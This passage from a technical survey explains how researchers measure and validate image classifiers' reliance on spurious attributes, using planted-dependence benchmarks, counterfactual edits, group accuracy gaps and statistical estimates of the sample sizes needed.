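The leg classifier never responds to a change in the water alone, yet its output depends on water within each class. This seems to contradict the result for labels that cause features. The explanation depends on why water and hidden legs occur together. If water causes birds to float with their legs hidden, then putting the same gull on water would also hide its legs, so the classifier isn't invariant in the paper's sense. If something else causes both, the causal graph is missing a common cause, and the paper warns that the independence can then be misleading. In both cases, the classifier's reliance on water is zero under the definition used here, which changes the attribute and holds everything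 else fixed.

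## Whether the metrics agree and find reliance that was planted

Researchers don't know how much an ordinary classifier relies on an attribute, so they can't check whether a metric measures it correctly. If the group gap is 20 points and the flip rate is 8%, either could be the more accurate measure. Two metrics can also agree when both are wrong, as the group gap and a test of conditional dependence do when conflicting birds are harder to recognise. Researchers therefore also test metrics on planted reliance, a dependence they build into a classifier so that they know the right answer.

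### Ways to plant reliance

One way to plant reliance is to skew the training data so that an attribute goes with a class, then train as usual. The network can use the attribute but doesn't have to. For example, the network that Goyal and colleagues trained on coloured bars ignored the colour. So the researcher has to confirm the reliance by changing the attribute, which a program can do exactly if the attribute is something like added noise or a rotation of the image.

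Another way to plant reliance is to combine two trained classifiers, for example by adding part of an eyebrow classifier's score to a smile classifier's score. The formula sets how much the eyebrow score contributes but not the total reliance on eyebrows, because the smile classifier may already respond to them.

A researcher can also attach a rule to an existing model, such as one that lowers its score for "bird" whenever the picture shows no beach. The rule needs a program that recognises beaches, so the model then relies on whatever that program labels as a beach.

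A convincing test also includes a classifier without the planted dependence, because a metric that always indicated reliance would pass a test made up only of planted cases. It varies the strength of the planted dependence too, because a metric could detect every case and still get the amount of reliance wrong.

### 130 models with a rule attached

Li and colleagues tested their software agent on 130 object-recognition models with 18 kinds of planted dependence. The models depend on the object's colour or material, its setting or background, or the age or sex of the person with it. Some dependences run against the usual pattern; for example, one apron detector responds more strongly to aprons worn by men.

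Each model has two parts. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, gives a score s for the object, say a bird. If it finds no bird, the model returns a low random score. If it finds one, a second program checks the picture for the attribute, such as a beach. This is SigLIP, which matches pictures to text, or FairFace, a face classifier, for age and sex. The output is then

output = s if the attribute is present, and (1 − α) × s if it is absent

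where α sets the strength of the dependence. For a bird with a score of 0.80, removing the beach lowers the output to 0.40 if α is 0.5 and to 0.08 if α is 0.9. Li and colleagues describe α as a multiplication factor and also write that a higher α means stronger reliance. The two statements fit together only if the score loses the share α, as in this formula.

The agent runs on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. It can run the model under test on any picture, look up the highest-scoring pictures in a fixed collection, and generate or edit pictures. It uses these tools to test one attribute after another until it reaches a conclusion, such as "the model favours beaches". A separate copy of the language model then writes descriptions of new pictures of the object, some with the attribute and some without, and an image generator makes the pictures. If the average scores of the two sets are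 too close, the agent looks for a better explanation. It can do this for up to ten rounds, but most runs stopped after two to four.

Li and colleagues tested each conclusion on twenty generated pictures, ten that should score high if the conclusion was right and ten that should score low. The predictiveness score is the share of the twenty that scored on the expected side of a threshold, so guessing would give about 0.5. Their agent beat a method that uses only the highest-scoring pictures, an agent that experiments but doesn't check its conclusion, and the best of ten runs of that same unchecked agent. Its score also rose from round to round towards that of the correct description. Scores were lower at α = 0.5 than at 0.9, probably because a confident detection that loses half its score can still rank above an unconfident one that loses nothing.

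GPT-4 also read the correct description and chose which of two conclusions was closer to it. At α = 0.9, it chose the agent's conclusion over another method's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference. The test forces a choice even when both conclusions are right or both are wrong, so it doesn't show how often the agent found the planted attribute.

The agent did worse on dependences that run against the usual pattern. A language model can predict without any experiment that an apron detector might favour women, so part of the agent's success on the ordinary cases may come from such predictions. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors limit which explanations the agent tests.

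Ten further models depended on two attributes. Five gave a full score only if both were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the agent found both attributes in 80% of these cases. The other five gave a full score if either was present, and the agent found both in only 20%. Li and colleagues think it probably stopped searching after finding one. The agent without the self-check never found both. Tests that remove one attribute at a time can generally miss this kind of reliance. If either a beach or wood is enough for a full score, removing the beach from a picture of a wooden bench doesn't change the score, even though the model uses beaches.

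The benchmark tests whether a method can name the attribute. The predictiveness score and the judge both grade a description in words, so neither tests an estimate of how much a model relies on the attribute. The same models could be used to test such estimates, because the rule determines the correct answer. Removing the attribute lowers the output by α × s. A researcher could average this drop over pictures and compare it with a measured causal concept effect. The correct answer would be only approximate, because Grounding DINO may find birds more easily on beaches and SigLIP will sometimes miss a beach.

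### A smile classifier with eyebrows added

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, reverse the usual counterfactual test by changing an image until the classifier's output falls, then using other classifiers to find out what changed. If lowering the "smiling" score also lowers the score of an arched-eyebrow classifier, the two classifiers probably use some of the same features.

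The edit uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, z, and rebuild the picture from it. The method calculates which change in z would lower the classifier's output fastest and moves z in that direction:

new z = z − λ × (gradient of the classifier's output with respect to z)

It increases λ until the output has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The result is the relative change,

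relative change = (change in the other classifier's output) / (change in the tested classifier's output)

where both changes compare the edited picture with the rebuilt original. If the "smiling" score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the eyebrow score from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the other classifier did not react, and a negative value means that its output rose.

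To plant a dependence, Cohen and colleagues combined two classifiers:

biased output = smiling + 0.3 × arched eyebrows

In the example picture, the relative change of the eyebrow classifier was 0.01 for the original smile classifier and 0.97 for the combined one, where the eyebrows also visibly changed. The method thus found the planted dependence and found none in the unmodified classifier, but this is only one picture at one strength.

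By the formula, eyebrows account for 0.3 × 0.97 = 0.29 of the drop in the combined classifier's output, and the smile accounts for the rest. The relative change of 0.97 means that the eyebrow score moved about as much as the tested score did, not that the classifier works almost entirely from eyebrows. Relative change would overstate the contribution of any easily edited feature with a small weight.

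Across 400 images per class, the method's results often differed from plain correlation. The labels "male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the training data and in the classifiers' predictions, but the relative change between them was low. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are barely correlated in the data, but their relative change was high.

Cohen and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on Waterbirds, using separate classifiers to recognise water and land. The table compares the relative changes with the bird classifiers' AUC on conflicting images, which is the probability that a randomly chosen waterbird gets a higher "waterbird" score than a randomly chosen landbird.

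| Training method | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC on conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The two measures rank the three classifiers in the same order, which is some evidence that they respond to the same thing. But the relative change for group DRO is 0.25, although that classifier does well on conflicting images. This may be because the water classifier was trained on Waterbirds images, in which water usually appears with a waterbird, so it may partly recognise the birds. A classifier that used only the bird would then also show a relative change above zero. Cohen and colleagues, who trained the water classifier, describe this problem in general terms, using the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both respond to beaches.

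On CelebA, the relative change between "blond hair" and "male" was close to zero, at −0.052 with ordinary training and 0.025 with group DRO. This is weak evidence that the classifiers ignore sex. The edit changes the image in whatever way lowers the "blond" score fastest, presumably by darkening the hair, so a classifier could also rely on sex without the edit changing it.

### Varying the strength of the correlation

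In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) trained classifiers on data in which the attribute matched the label in 50% to 99% of examples. For each classifier, they recorded accuracy by group and how much the predicted probability changed when they changed the attribute. Their only image dataset shows the handwritten digits 3 and 4 on a red or green background, and the label depends on the combination of digit and colour. The spurious attribute is rotation, so a program can edit it perfectly by rotating the image.

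They compared ordinary training with several methods meant to reduce reliance, including their own, AutoACER. AutoACER adds a training penalty when changing an attribute alters the output by more or less than the attribute's estimated effect on the true label. If the attribute has no effect on the label, the penalty pushes the classifier to give the same output before and after the change.

On an artificial text dataset, the two kinds of measure mostly agreed. AutoACER had a much lower change in probability than ordinary training and a higher average group accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on aligned and conflicting examples. As the correlation grew, its accuracy on aligned examples stayed about the same, while that of the other methods rose, as we would expect if they were using the attribute. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features whose link to the label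 is stable across several datasets, was an exception. It had a low change in probability but poor accuracy. This can happen because a classifier can ignore the attribute and still be bad at the task.

On the rotated digits, nearly all methods had about the same average group accuracy, but AutoACER had a much lower change in probability at every strength of correlation. Averaging the two groups hides the gap between them. The toy classifier's average of 0.82, for example, is also the average for a classifier that ignores the background and recognises 82% of birds. Kumar and colleagues also report the groups separately. AutoACER was more accurate than the other methods on conflicting digits and, when the correlation was strong, less accurate on aligned ones, so the group gap agrees with the change in probability on this dataset. Worst-group accuracy was similar or better for AutoACER, so it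 was a less sensitive measure.

The measures disagreed on tweets labelled by sentiment, where the spurious attribute was the author's race, inferred from dialect. Adding edited copies of the tweets to the training data gave the best average and worst-group accuracy, but the resulting classifier's predictions changed more with dialect than those of a classifier trained the ordinary way. Anyone choosing by worst-group accuracy would have picked a classifier that relied more on the attribute. Kumar and colleagues could not explain the gain in accuracy. The gain disappeared when they halved the number of original tweets before adding copies, so it may come from having more varied training text.

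The change in probability is also questionable for the tweets. GPT-3.5 rewrote them in the other dialect, and one published rewrite adds a hashtag about cravings for a restaurant chain. A classifier could react to such additions. AutoACER's training penalty targets almost the same quantity as the change in probability and uses the same kind of edit. AutoACER's low value therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier would ignore dialect in tweets that nobody had rewritten.

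In the real text datasets, Kumar and colleagues strengthened the correlation by removing conflicting texts while keeping the number of aligned texts fixed, so a stronger correlation also meant fewer training examples. With 5,000 aligned tweets, a 90% correlation leaves about 560 conflicting tweets and a 99% correlation leaves about 50. Accuracy on conflicting tweets could fall just because the classifier had fewer examples to train on, so Kumar and colleagues warn against comparing results across correlation strengths.

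The digits can also be used to check estimates made without editing the pictures, because rotation has no effect on the true label and the correct estimate of its causal effect is therefore zero. Kumar and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the picture and the attribute, then compared its predictions for the two values of the attribute. The estimate was 0.02 when rotation and label were unrelated and 0.27 when they matched 99% of the time. These estimates are of an effect on the label, not of a classifier's reliance, but strong correlation makes conditional dependence hard to test for the same reason: few examples separate the attribute from everything else.

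### Flip rates and group gaps for the same classifiers

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, measured both the flip rate and the group gap within a class on photographs of faces. A classifier is counterfactually fair if its prediction stays the same when a person's sex changes, and the flip rate measures departures from this. By group fairness they mean equalized odds, the condition that a test of conditional dependence checks. To measure departures from it, they compare men and women within each of the two classes and take the largest difference in how often the classifier gives a label.

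To get the flip rate, they used InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows text instructions, to turn men into women and women into men. They made 720 edited pairs from CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, and 632 from LFW, another collection of face photographs, where the task was to recognise a smile. Five people then checked each pair against a list of features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline. Only pairs that at least three of them accepted were kept, 230 from CelebA and 144 from LFW.

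Five other people reviewed the surviving pairs. They found that the sex had changed as intended in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Blond hair, grey hair and smiles stayed the same in an average of 96.0% and 93.8% of pairs, respectively. The edits therefore mostly worked, but the editor tended to remove make-up when it turned women into men. The first reviewers accepted this, so the flip rate measures reliance on visible sex traits together with make-up. They also rejected 80% of the CelebA edits that started from a man and 57% of those that started from a woman. About two thirds of the surviving pairs therefore start from a woman, and a classifier that responds differently to the two directions would have a different flip rate on a balanced set.

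Even with ordinary training, the two measures rank the classifiers' reliance on sex in opposite orders. The blond-hair classifier has a flip rate of 10.3% and a gap of 47.1 points, while the smile classifier has a flip rate of 18.1% and a gap of 7.7 points. Suppose half of the CelebA pairs show blond people and the gap arises among them. If sex alone caused the gap, at least 47% of those people's labels would have to flip, or about 24% of all labels. The observed 10.3% is less than half of that, so much of the gap probably has another source.

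Jung and colleagues argue that this source is a third attribute, such as hair length, that is correlated with sex but not caused by it. Editing the sex leaves hair length unchanged, so a classifier could pass the editing test perfectly and still treat men and women differently because it responds to hair length. The leg classifier from the previous section has the same structure, with legs in place of hair.

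They prove a limit on how large the gap can be in this case. For a counterfactually fair classifier, and for any class and any label,

gap ≤ average over the class features of [ largest change in P(label) from changing the third attribute ]

The class features are the parts of the picture that the class determines, such as hair colour. The proof works because the prediction can then depend only on the class features and the third attribute, here hair length. Within a class, the class features are distributed alike for men and women, so only a difference in hair length can cause a gap. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of blond people with long hair "blond" and 45% of those with short hair. If 90% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, it labels 90% of blond women and 50% of blond men correctly, a gap of 40 points, which is within the limit of 50. The gap would be zero if blond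 men and women had long hair equally often, so the theorem allows a large gap but does not guarantee one.

The explanation was tested on CIFAR-10B, a dataset of small photographs in two classes with planted correlations. Random noise stands in for sex and appears in 80% of the pictures in one class and 20% in the other. A change in contrast stands in for hair length and usually appears together with the noise. A program adds both, so the edits are exact and a disagreement between the metrics cannot come from flawed edits.

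Jung and colleagues compared ordinary training with two other methods. Counterfactual pairing penalises the network if its output differs between a picture and its edited copy. Counterfactual knowledge distillation trains a network so that its output for both versions matches the average output of an ordinarily trained network. The third column of figures gives the flip rate when they changed hair length or contrast instead.

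| Data and training method | Flip rate, sex or noise | Gap within a class | Flip rate, hair length or contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| CelebA, pairing | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| CelebA, distillation | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10B, ordinary | 17.9% | 27.5 points | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10B, pairing | 2.1% | 33.2 points | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10B, distillation | 2.9% | 7.3 points | 11.7% |

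Pairing cut the flip rate to about a quarter of its earlier value on CelebA and about an eighth on CIFAR-10B, yet the gap grew on both. On CIFAR-10B, the network's reliance on contrast nearly doubled. Jung and colleagues suggest that a network trained to ignore one easy cue turns to another, and the last column supports this. The 2.5% flip rate on CelebA is only about 6 pairs out of 230, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the planted dataset shows the same pattern.

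Flip rates and gaps therefore cannot be used interchangeably, and the difference matters most after someone has trained a classifier to do well on one of them. The two metrics agreed better across five methods that aim to reduce the gap. On CelebA, all five methods lowered both metrics, and the two rankings of the methods differed only in the order of two of them. Jung and colleagues conclude that these methods hardly affect the flip rate. That fits the results on LFW, where the best method lowered it from 18.1% to 15.8%, but on CelebA one method more than halved it, from 10.3% to 4.6%.

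Adding edited copies to the training data had opposite effects in the two studies. On CelebA faces, it cut the flip rate from 10.3% to 4.7% but left the gap almost unchanged, at 44.7 points. On the tweets that Kumar and colleagues used, it improved accuracy by group but increased the effect of the edit. Because the direction of the disagreement depends on the data, a researcher cannot correct one measure to obtain the other.

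### Screening cues before editing

Comparing groups takes much less work than editing, so a researcher could compare groups first to choose which attributes to edit. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for the word "never". The program keeps the patterns that are associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. In MultiNLI, the odds that a sentence pair is labelled a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains "never".

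The screen then uses texts that contain the pattern but whose correct label is not the one associated with it. The pattern passes if the classifier gives these texts the associated label significantly more often than it gives that label to texts without the pattern. In the toy example, this means comparing how often the classifier labels landbirds "waterbird" on water (28%) and on land (8%).

For each pattern that passes, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove it while preserving the meaning. The line of code checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with the feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label significantly and by more than a set minimum.

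The edits confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for BERT, an older language network, and 6 for its successor RoBERTa. If all ten had already passed the screen for both networks, the edits agreed with the screen on nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. If some had failed it, the two tests agreed more closely. The confirmed patterns include two known weaknesses of such classifiers, which treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another and negation as a sign of contradiction. For sentiment classifiers, the edits confirmed none of the patterns, and retraining based on the unconfirmed patterns did not help. This supports the edits only indirectly, because the networks' true reliance on the patterns is unknown.

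The confirmation is weaker when a text contains several of the patterns, because GPT-4o by default removes them together and each pattern whose removal the code verifies gets the credit. If "never" and "nobody" often occur together and the classifier uses only "never", both could be confirmed.

With images, a researcher can follow the same order of steps, comparing groups in existing photographs for many attributes and then making edits only for the attributes that look suspicious. Each edit can still be checked independently. The exact test for the pattern does not carry over, because no code can decide without error whether a photograph shows water. An image version would need a detector, whose mistakes would affect both the group comparisons and the checks on the edits. Editing an image can also leave blur or distortion, which rewriting a text does not, so images need placebo edits as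 well.

A screen based on groups can also discard an attribute that the classifier uses. The toy classifier relied on the background, but its group gap was zero when the conflicting birds were easier to recognise, so the screen would have discarded the background before the editing stage. The screen saves work but cannot reliably rule out reliance, so a researcher with one named attribute to test should edit the images regardless of the group gap.

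### Which metrics have faced a known answer

The table lists the studies that ran each metric, or a close variant, on a classifier with planted or otherwise known reliance. The measure that Jung and colleagues used appears twice because it is both a group gap and a measure of conditional dependence. The last column covers the small network of Reimers, Runge and Denzler, where the single filter shows directly which pattern the network uses. An empty cell means that none of these studies tested that combination.

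| Metric | Skewed training data | Two classifiers combined | Rule attached to a model | Network small enough to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual editing | Goyal and colleagues (bar colour, pasted objects); Penzel and Denzler (fur colour); Kumar and colleagues (rotation); Jung and colleagues (noise) | Cohen and colleagues (eyebrows, one picture) | Li and colleagues (18 kinds of attribute, generated pictures) | |
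| Group comparison | Kumar and colleagues (rotation); Jung and colleagues (noise) | | | |
| Spuriosity ranking | | | | |
| Conditional dependence | Jung and colleagues (noise) | | | Reimers, Runge and Denzler (seven patterns) |

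## How many images a reliable estimate needs

Measured accuracy depends partly on luck, because another random set of test images would contain more or fewer that the classifier gets wrong. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a classifier with true accuracy p, tested on n independently chosen images, it is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The toy classifier is right on 72% of conflicting images. Its interval is ±12 points with 50 such images, ±9 with 100 and ±3.5 with 642. Halving the width takes four times as many images.

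The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty without a formula. It draws images at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recomputes the accuracy. It repeats this thousands of times, and the 95% interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) used 5,000 resampled sets for a group of 42 cases, 45.2% of which had been flagged by an early-warning system. The bootstrap interval ran from 31% to 60%, and the formula gives 30% to 60%.

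The formula fails when accuracy is close to 0 or 1. A classifier that gets 10 out of 10 images right would have an interval of ±0. The Wilson interval, which *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, uses for accuracy, avoids this:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

For 10 out of 10 it gives 72% to 100%.

### Group sizes in Waterbirds and CelebA

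The estimate's reliability depends on the size of the smallest group, not the whole test set. The table lists the group sizes in *Mind the GAP* (2024) and the interval each test group would give at an accuracy of 0.72.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Interval on the test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | ±1.9 points |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | ±1.9 |
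| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | ±3.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | ±3.5 |
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 | ±0.9 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 | ±1.0 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 | ±1.8 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 | ±6.6 |

Idrissi and colleagues label the 56 training images as landbirds on water, but they are waterbirds on land according to Sagawa and colleagues and later tables. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses the same validation groups for Waterbirds and the same training groups for CelebA, so these limits also apply to current results.

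Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds test set because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure accuracy on reliably. If only 5% of the 1,284 test waterbirds had been on land, as in training, that group would have had 64 images and a confidence interval of ±11 points. They could not do the same for CelebA because they had no way to produce more photographs of blond men.

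In a group of 180 photographs, each one changes the accuracy by 0.56 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 86.7% and 88.3% on CelebA for two versions of group DRO, their method of training on the worst group. If the worst group both times was the 180 photographs of blond men, the two versions differ by three photographs, with 156 correct for one and 159 for the other.

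Published error bars often leave out the uncertainty that comes from having few images. Idrissi and colleagues trained each network five times and reported the standard deviation between runs, which was 3.7 points for standard training on CelebA. Every run used the same 180 blond men, so this figure doesn't include the standard error of up to 3 points that comes from having only 180 of them. More training runs would not reduce that error. The intervals in *Fairness Theatre* are computed for a fixed trained model, so they leave out the variation between training runs.

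Validation groups are often smaller still, and researchers use them to choose between networks. *SAGE* (2026) lists 81 validation images for MetaShift, another benchmark with four groups. With about 20 images per group, an accuracy of 0.72 has an interval of ±20 points, so choosing the network with the best worst-group accuracy is close to choosing at random.

### Why pairs need fewer images

Suppose we want to estimate the toy's group gap of 0.20 to within ±5 points. The gap compares two separate sets of images, so their variances add up. For an interval of ±w, the number of images needed in each set is

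n = (1.96 / w)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] = 1,537 × (0.0736 + 0.2016) = 423

In an edited pair, the same bird appears in both images. A bird that the classifier can't recognise on either background adds nothing to the difference, so only the pairs whose correctness changes matter. If b is the share that go from right to wrong and c the share that go from wrong to right, the number of pairs is

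n = (1.96 / w)² × [ b + c − (b − c)² ]

With a perfect edit of aligned images, b = 0.20 and c = 0, so the formula gives 1,537 × 0.16 = 246 pairs. The unpaired comparison needs 846 different photographs for the same precision.

Pairing helps more when the effect is small. If the edit lowers accuracy only from 0.92 to 0.90, measuring the drop to within ±1 point takes about 750 pairs, compared with about 6,300 images in each of two unpaired groups.

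Editing artefacts reduce this advantage. If the editor also turns 4% of answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, b rises to 0.24 and c to 0.04. The estimated drop is still 0.20 on average, but a reliable estimate now needs 369 pairs.

Adding a placebo edit of each image at least doubles the number of edits. The corrected drop is the drop from the real edit minus the drop from the placebo, so accuracy on the original images cancels out, leaving accuracy after the placebo minus accuracy after the real edit. If both edits damage the same birds, that damage also cancels, and 246 source images (492 edits) are enough. If each edit spoils recognition on a different 4% of images, the estimate needs 369 source images (738 edits). Running the placebo on a separate set of images instead would take about 340 images in each set.

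Failed edits raise the number of source images needed. To get 246 usable pairs, an editor that passes its check 86.6% of the time needs about 285 source images, and one that passes 35% of the time needs about 700. Some failures may also go unnoticed. If a quarter of the edits leave the water in place, dividing the measured drop by the success rate of 0.75 corrects it but widens the interval by a third, and getting back to ±5 points takes about 350 pairs. The success rate is also uncertain. If people checked 100 pairs and accepted 75, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.83, which alone could put the corrected drop anywhere from 0.18 to 0.23.

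### Several edits of one image

Edited versions of the same photograph don't count as separate images. Suppose a researcher pastes each gull from 50 photographs onto five forest backgrounds, which gives 250 pairs. In the toy example, whether the background decides the answer depends only on the photograph, so the classifier's answer changes for all five versions of a gull or for none. The 250 pairs then carry only as much information as 50, and the interval is ±11 points instead of the ±5 that 250 separate photographs would give.

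Usually the versions agree only partly. With k edits of each of m photographs, and a correlation of ρ between the results for two edits of the same photograph,

effective number of pairs = m × k / [ 1 + (k − 1) × ρ ]

With ρ = 0.5, the 250 pairs give about as precise an estimate as 83 independent pairs. The same caution applies to the 5,040 edited portraits that Seo and colleagues made from 84 photographs, because each editor's percentages come from 1,680 edits of only 84 people.

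The bootstrap handles this without an estimate of ρ if it resamples source photographs instead of pairs. Each time it draws a gull photograph, it includes all five edits of that photograph and any placebo edits. If several photographs show the same person or come from the same burst of shots, the researcher should resample people or bursts.

### The lowest of several accuracies

Measured worst-group accuracy underestimates the true value on average when several groups are about equally hard, because the lowest score tends to come from a group that scored low by chance. With four groups of 100 images, all with a true accuracy of 0.80, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.04. The lowest of the four is on average about 1.03 standard errors below the true value, so the expected worst-group accuracy is 0.76. With 25 images per group it is 0.72. With 16 groups of 100 images (two classes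 split by three yes-or-no attributes), it is 0.73.

The bias is only one to two points for groups the size of those in the Waterbirds and CelebA test sets. It is close to zero when one group is much harder than the rest, because that group then has the lowest accuracy regardless of sampling noise. So the bias is most misleading for a classifier that performs equally well on all groups, since it makes the classifier appear to do worse on some of them.

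Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in every common summary of differences between groups, including the highest accuracy minus the lowest. They could derive an exact correction for one of them, the variance of accuracy across groups. On average,

measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

so subtracting the last term gives an unbiased estimate. Suppose four groups of 25 images have accuracies of 0.88, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.72. Their variance is 0.0053, but the average squared standard error is 0.0062. The corrected variance is below zero, which Lum and colleagues would report as zero. A difference of 16 points between the best and the worst group is no more than chance would produce here.

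Sampling noise inflates the estimated variance in accuracy between groups, and an ordinary bootstrap inflates it further. It resamples data that already contain sampling noise, so each bootstrap accuracy has roughly twice the noise variance of the original. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true accuracy. The 95% bootstrap interval for the variance contained the true value, zero, in none of 1,000 simulations, even when they subtracted the usual correction from each bootstrap sample. Subtracting about twice as much raised the share to 99.7%. When true accuracy ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the interval contained the true variance in 15.4% of simulations with no correction, 67.6% with the usual correction and 94.9% with the double correction. On census data, a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year seemed to detect high earners at clearly different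 rates across racial and age groups, but with the double correction, the interval for the variance in those rates included zero.

That correction doesn't apply to the minimum. One alternative is to find the worst group on half of the images and measure its accuracy on the other half. This keeps luck in choosing the group from biasing its figure, but the chosen group may not be the true worst. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) instead reports two limits. It computes each group's accuracy plus and minus 1.64 standard errors, then takes the lowest upper limit and the lowest lower limit. For the four groups above, these are 0.87 and 0.57, which show the uncertainty that a single figure of 0.72 leaves out. The two limits can belong to different groups. Ten images with an accuracy of 0.80 have a lower limit of 0.59, while 1,000 images with an accuracy of 0.75 have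 one of 0.73, so the small group could be the worse one despite its higher score.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Statisticians have long made estimates for small groups more precise by using data from similar groups. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, fit a statistical model to a classifier's scores across all groups and calculate each group's performance from it. They tested this on a system that predicts hospital readmission, using 5,000 patients to estimate its performance on the full set of 96,229 admissions. Estimates improved most for the smallest groups. But in a simulation where the scores depended on combinations of traits, a model that ignored the combinations gave worse estimates than using each group's own data alone. The model's poor fit to held-out data revealed the problem, so Miller and colleagues advise using only each group's own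 data when the fit is poor.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded answers each. Their best method reduced the typical error from 8.2 points to 5.9. Most of the gain came from knowing how many earlier models had answered each question correctly, and pulling each estimate towards the average of the others achieved little by itself. A similar record could help with images, since the share of other classifiers that recognise a bird indicates how hard it is to identify. Weak information can increase the error, which rose to about 10.5 points when Kawano and colleagues used one earlier model's answers as predictions without adjusting for their quality.

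This kind of averaging is risky for measuring reliance. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

estimate = γ × (the group's own accuracy) + (1 − γ) × (accuracy predicted from the other groups), with γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

where σ is how much groups typically differ from the prediction and d is the group's squared standard error. Suppose 25 conflicting images have an accuracy of 0.72, the other groups average 0.92, and σ is 5 points. Then γ is 0.24 and the estimate is 0.87, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 5. The model has to include whether a group is conflicting, so that it borrows from other conflicting groups and not from aligned ones.

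### Spurious gaps for one class and for many

Moayeri and colleagues compared the ten images at each end of a class's spuriosity ranking. If accuracy is 0.90 at the top and 0.70 at the bottom, the interval for that one class is

±1.96 × √( (0.09 + 0.21) / 10 ) = ±34 points

The margin of error on the gap is about ±34 points for a single class. Averaging over the 357 classes reduces it to 34/√357, or about ±2 points. The finding that a model does worse on images without the cue is therefore reliable for ImageNet as a whole, but the measured gap for hummingbirds or otters alone could easily have the wrong sign. If the true gap were 20 points, a single model's measured gap would be negative about 12% of the time by chance. Some of the negative gaps that Moayeri and colleagues found may be noise of this kind, though averaging over 89 models removes part of it.

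Noise is unlikely to explain the most extreme cases. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, a second set of ImageNet labels marked several objects in 80% of the validation images ranked in the top tenth for spuriosity and in 8% of those in the bottom tenth. Each class has 50 validation images, so these percentages are 20 of 25 images and 2 of 25, and 25 images per group are enough to detect a difference that large.

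Moayeri and colleagues also report that the gaps vary 3.1 times as much across classes as across models, and take this as evidence that training data matter more than the model. But each class's average gap is based on 20 images, while each model's is based on 7,140 (20 from each of 357 classes). Averaging a class's gap over models can't remove all the noise, because every model is tested on the same 20 images. Part of the variation between classes must therefore be chance. Subtracting the noise variance, as Lum and colleagues do, would show how much variation remains.

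Measuring one class's gap to within ±10 points takes about 116 images at each end, more than twice the 50 validation images ImageNet has for the whole class.

The noise also accounts for the random baseline that Hosseini and colleagues used for vision-language models, which was the largest gap from 16 random rankings. GPT-4o-mini recognised the object in about 78% of the COCO images at the two ends of the real rankings. At that rate, with 100 images at each end, the gap for a random ranking has a standard error of 5.9 points, and the largest of 16 such gaps is on average 1.77 standard errors above zero, or 10.4 points. They measured 10.6 points. The match is partly luck, because they asked each question in three wordings, but rankings that contain no information can still produce a gap of about 10 points.

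### The power of a within-class test

A test of conditional dependence asks a yes-or-no question, so the relevant figure is its power, the probability that it detects a dependence of a given size. For a comparison of two accuracies within a class, at the 1% significance level and with 80% power, each group needs

n = (2.58 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

images. Detecting 0.92 against 0.72 takes 81 images per group. Detecting 0.92 against 0.87 takes about 870, because a difference a quarter of the size needs roughly 16 times as many images, less a discount for the lower variance of higher accuracies. In CelebA, with 180 blond men and 2,480 blond women, the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is about 10 points. Adding more women would hardly help, since almost all the uncertainty comes from the men.

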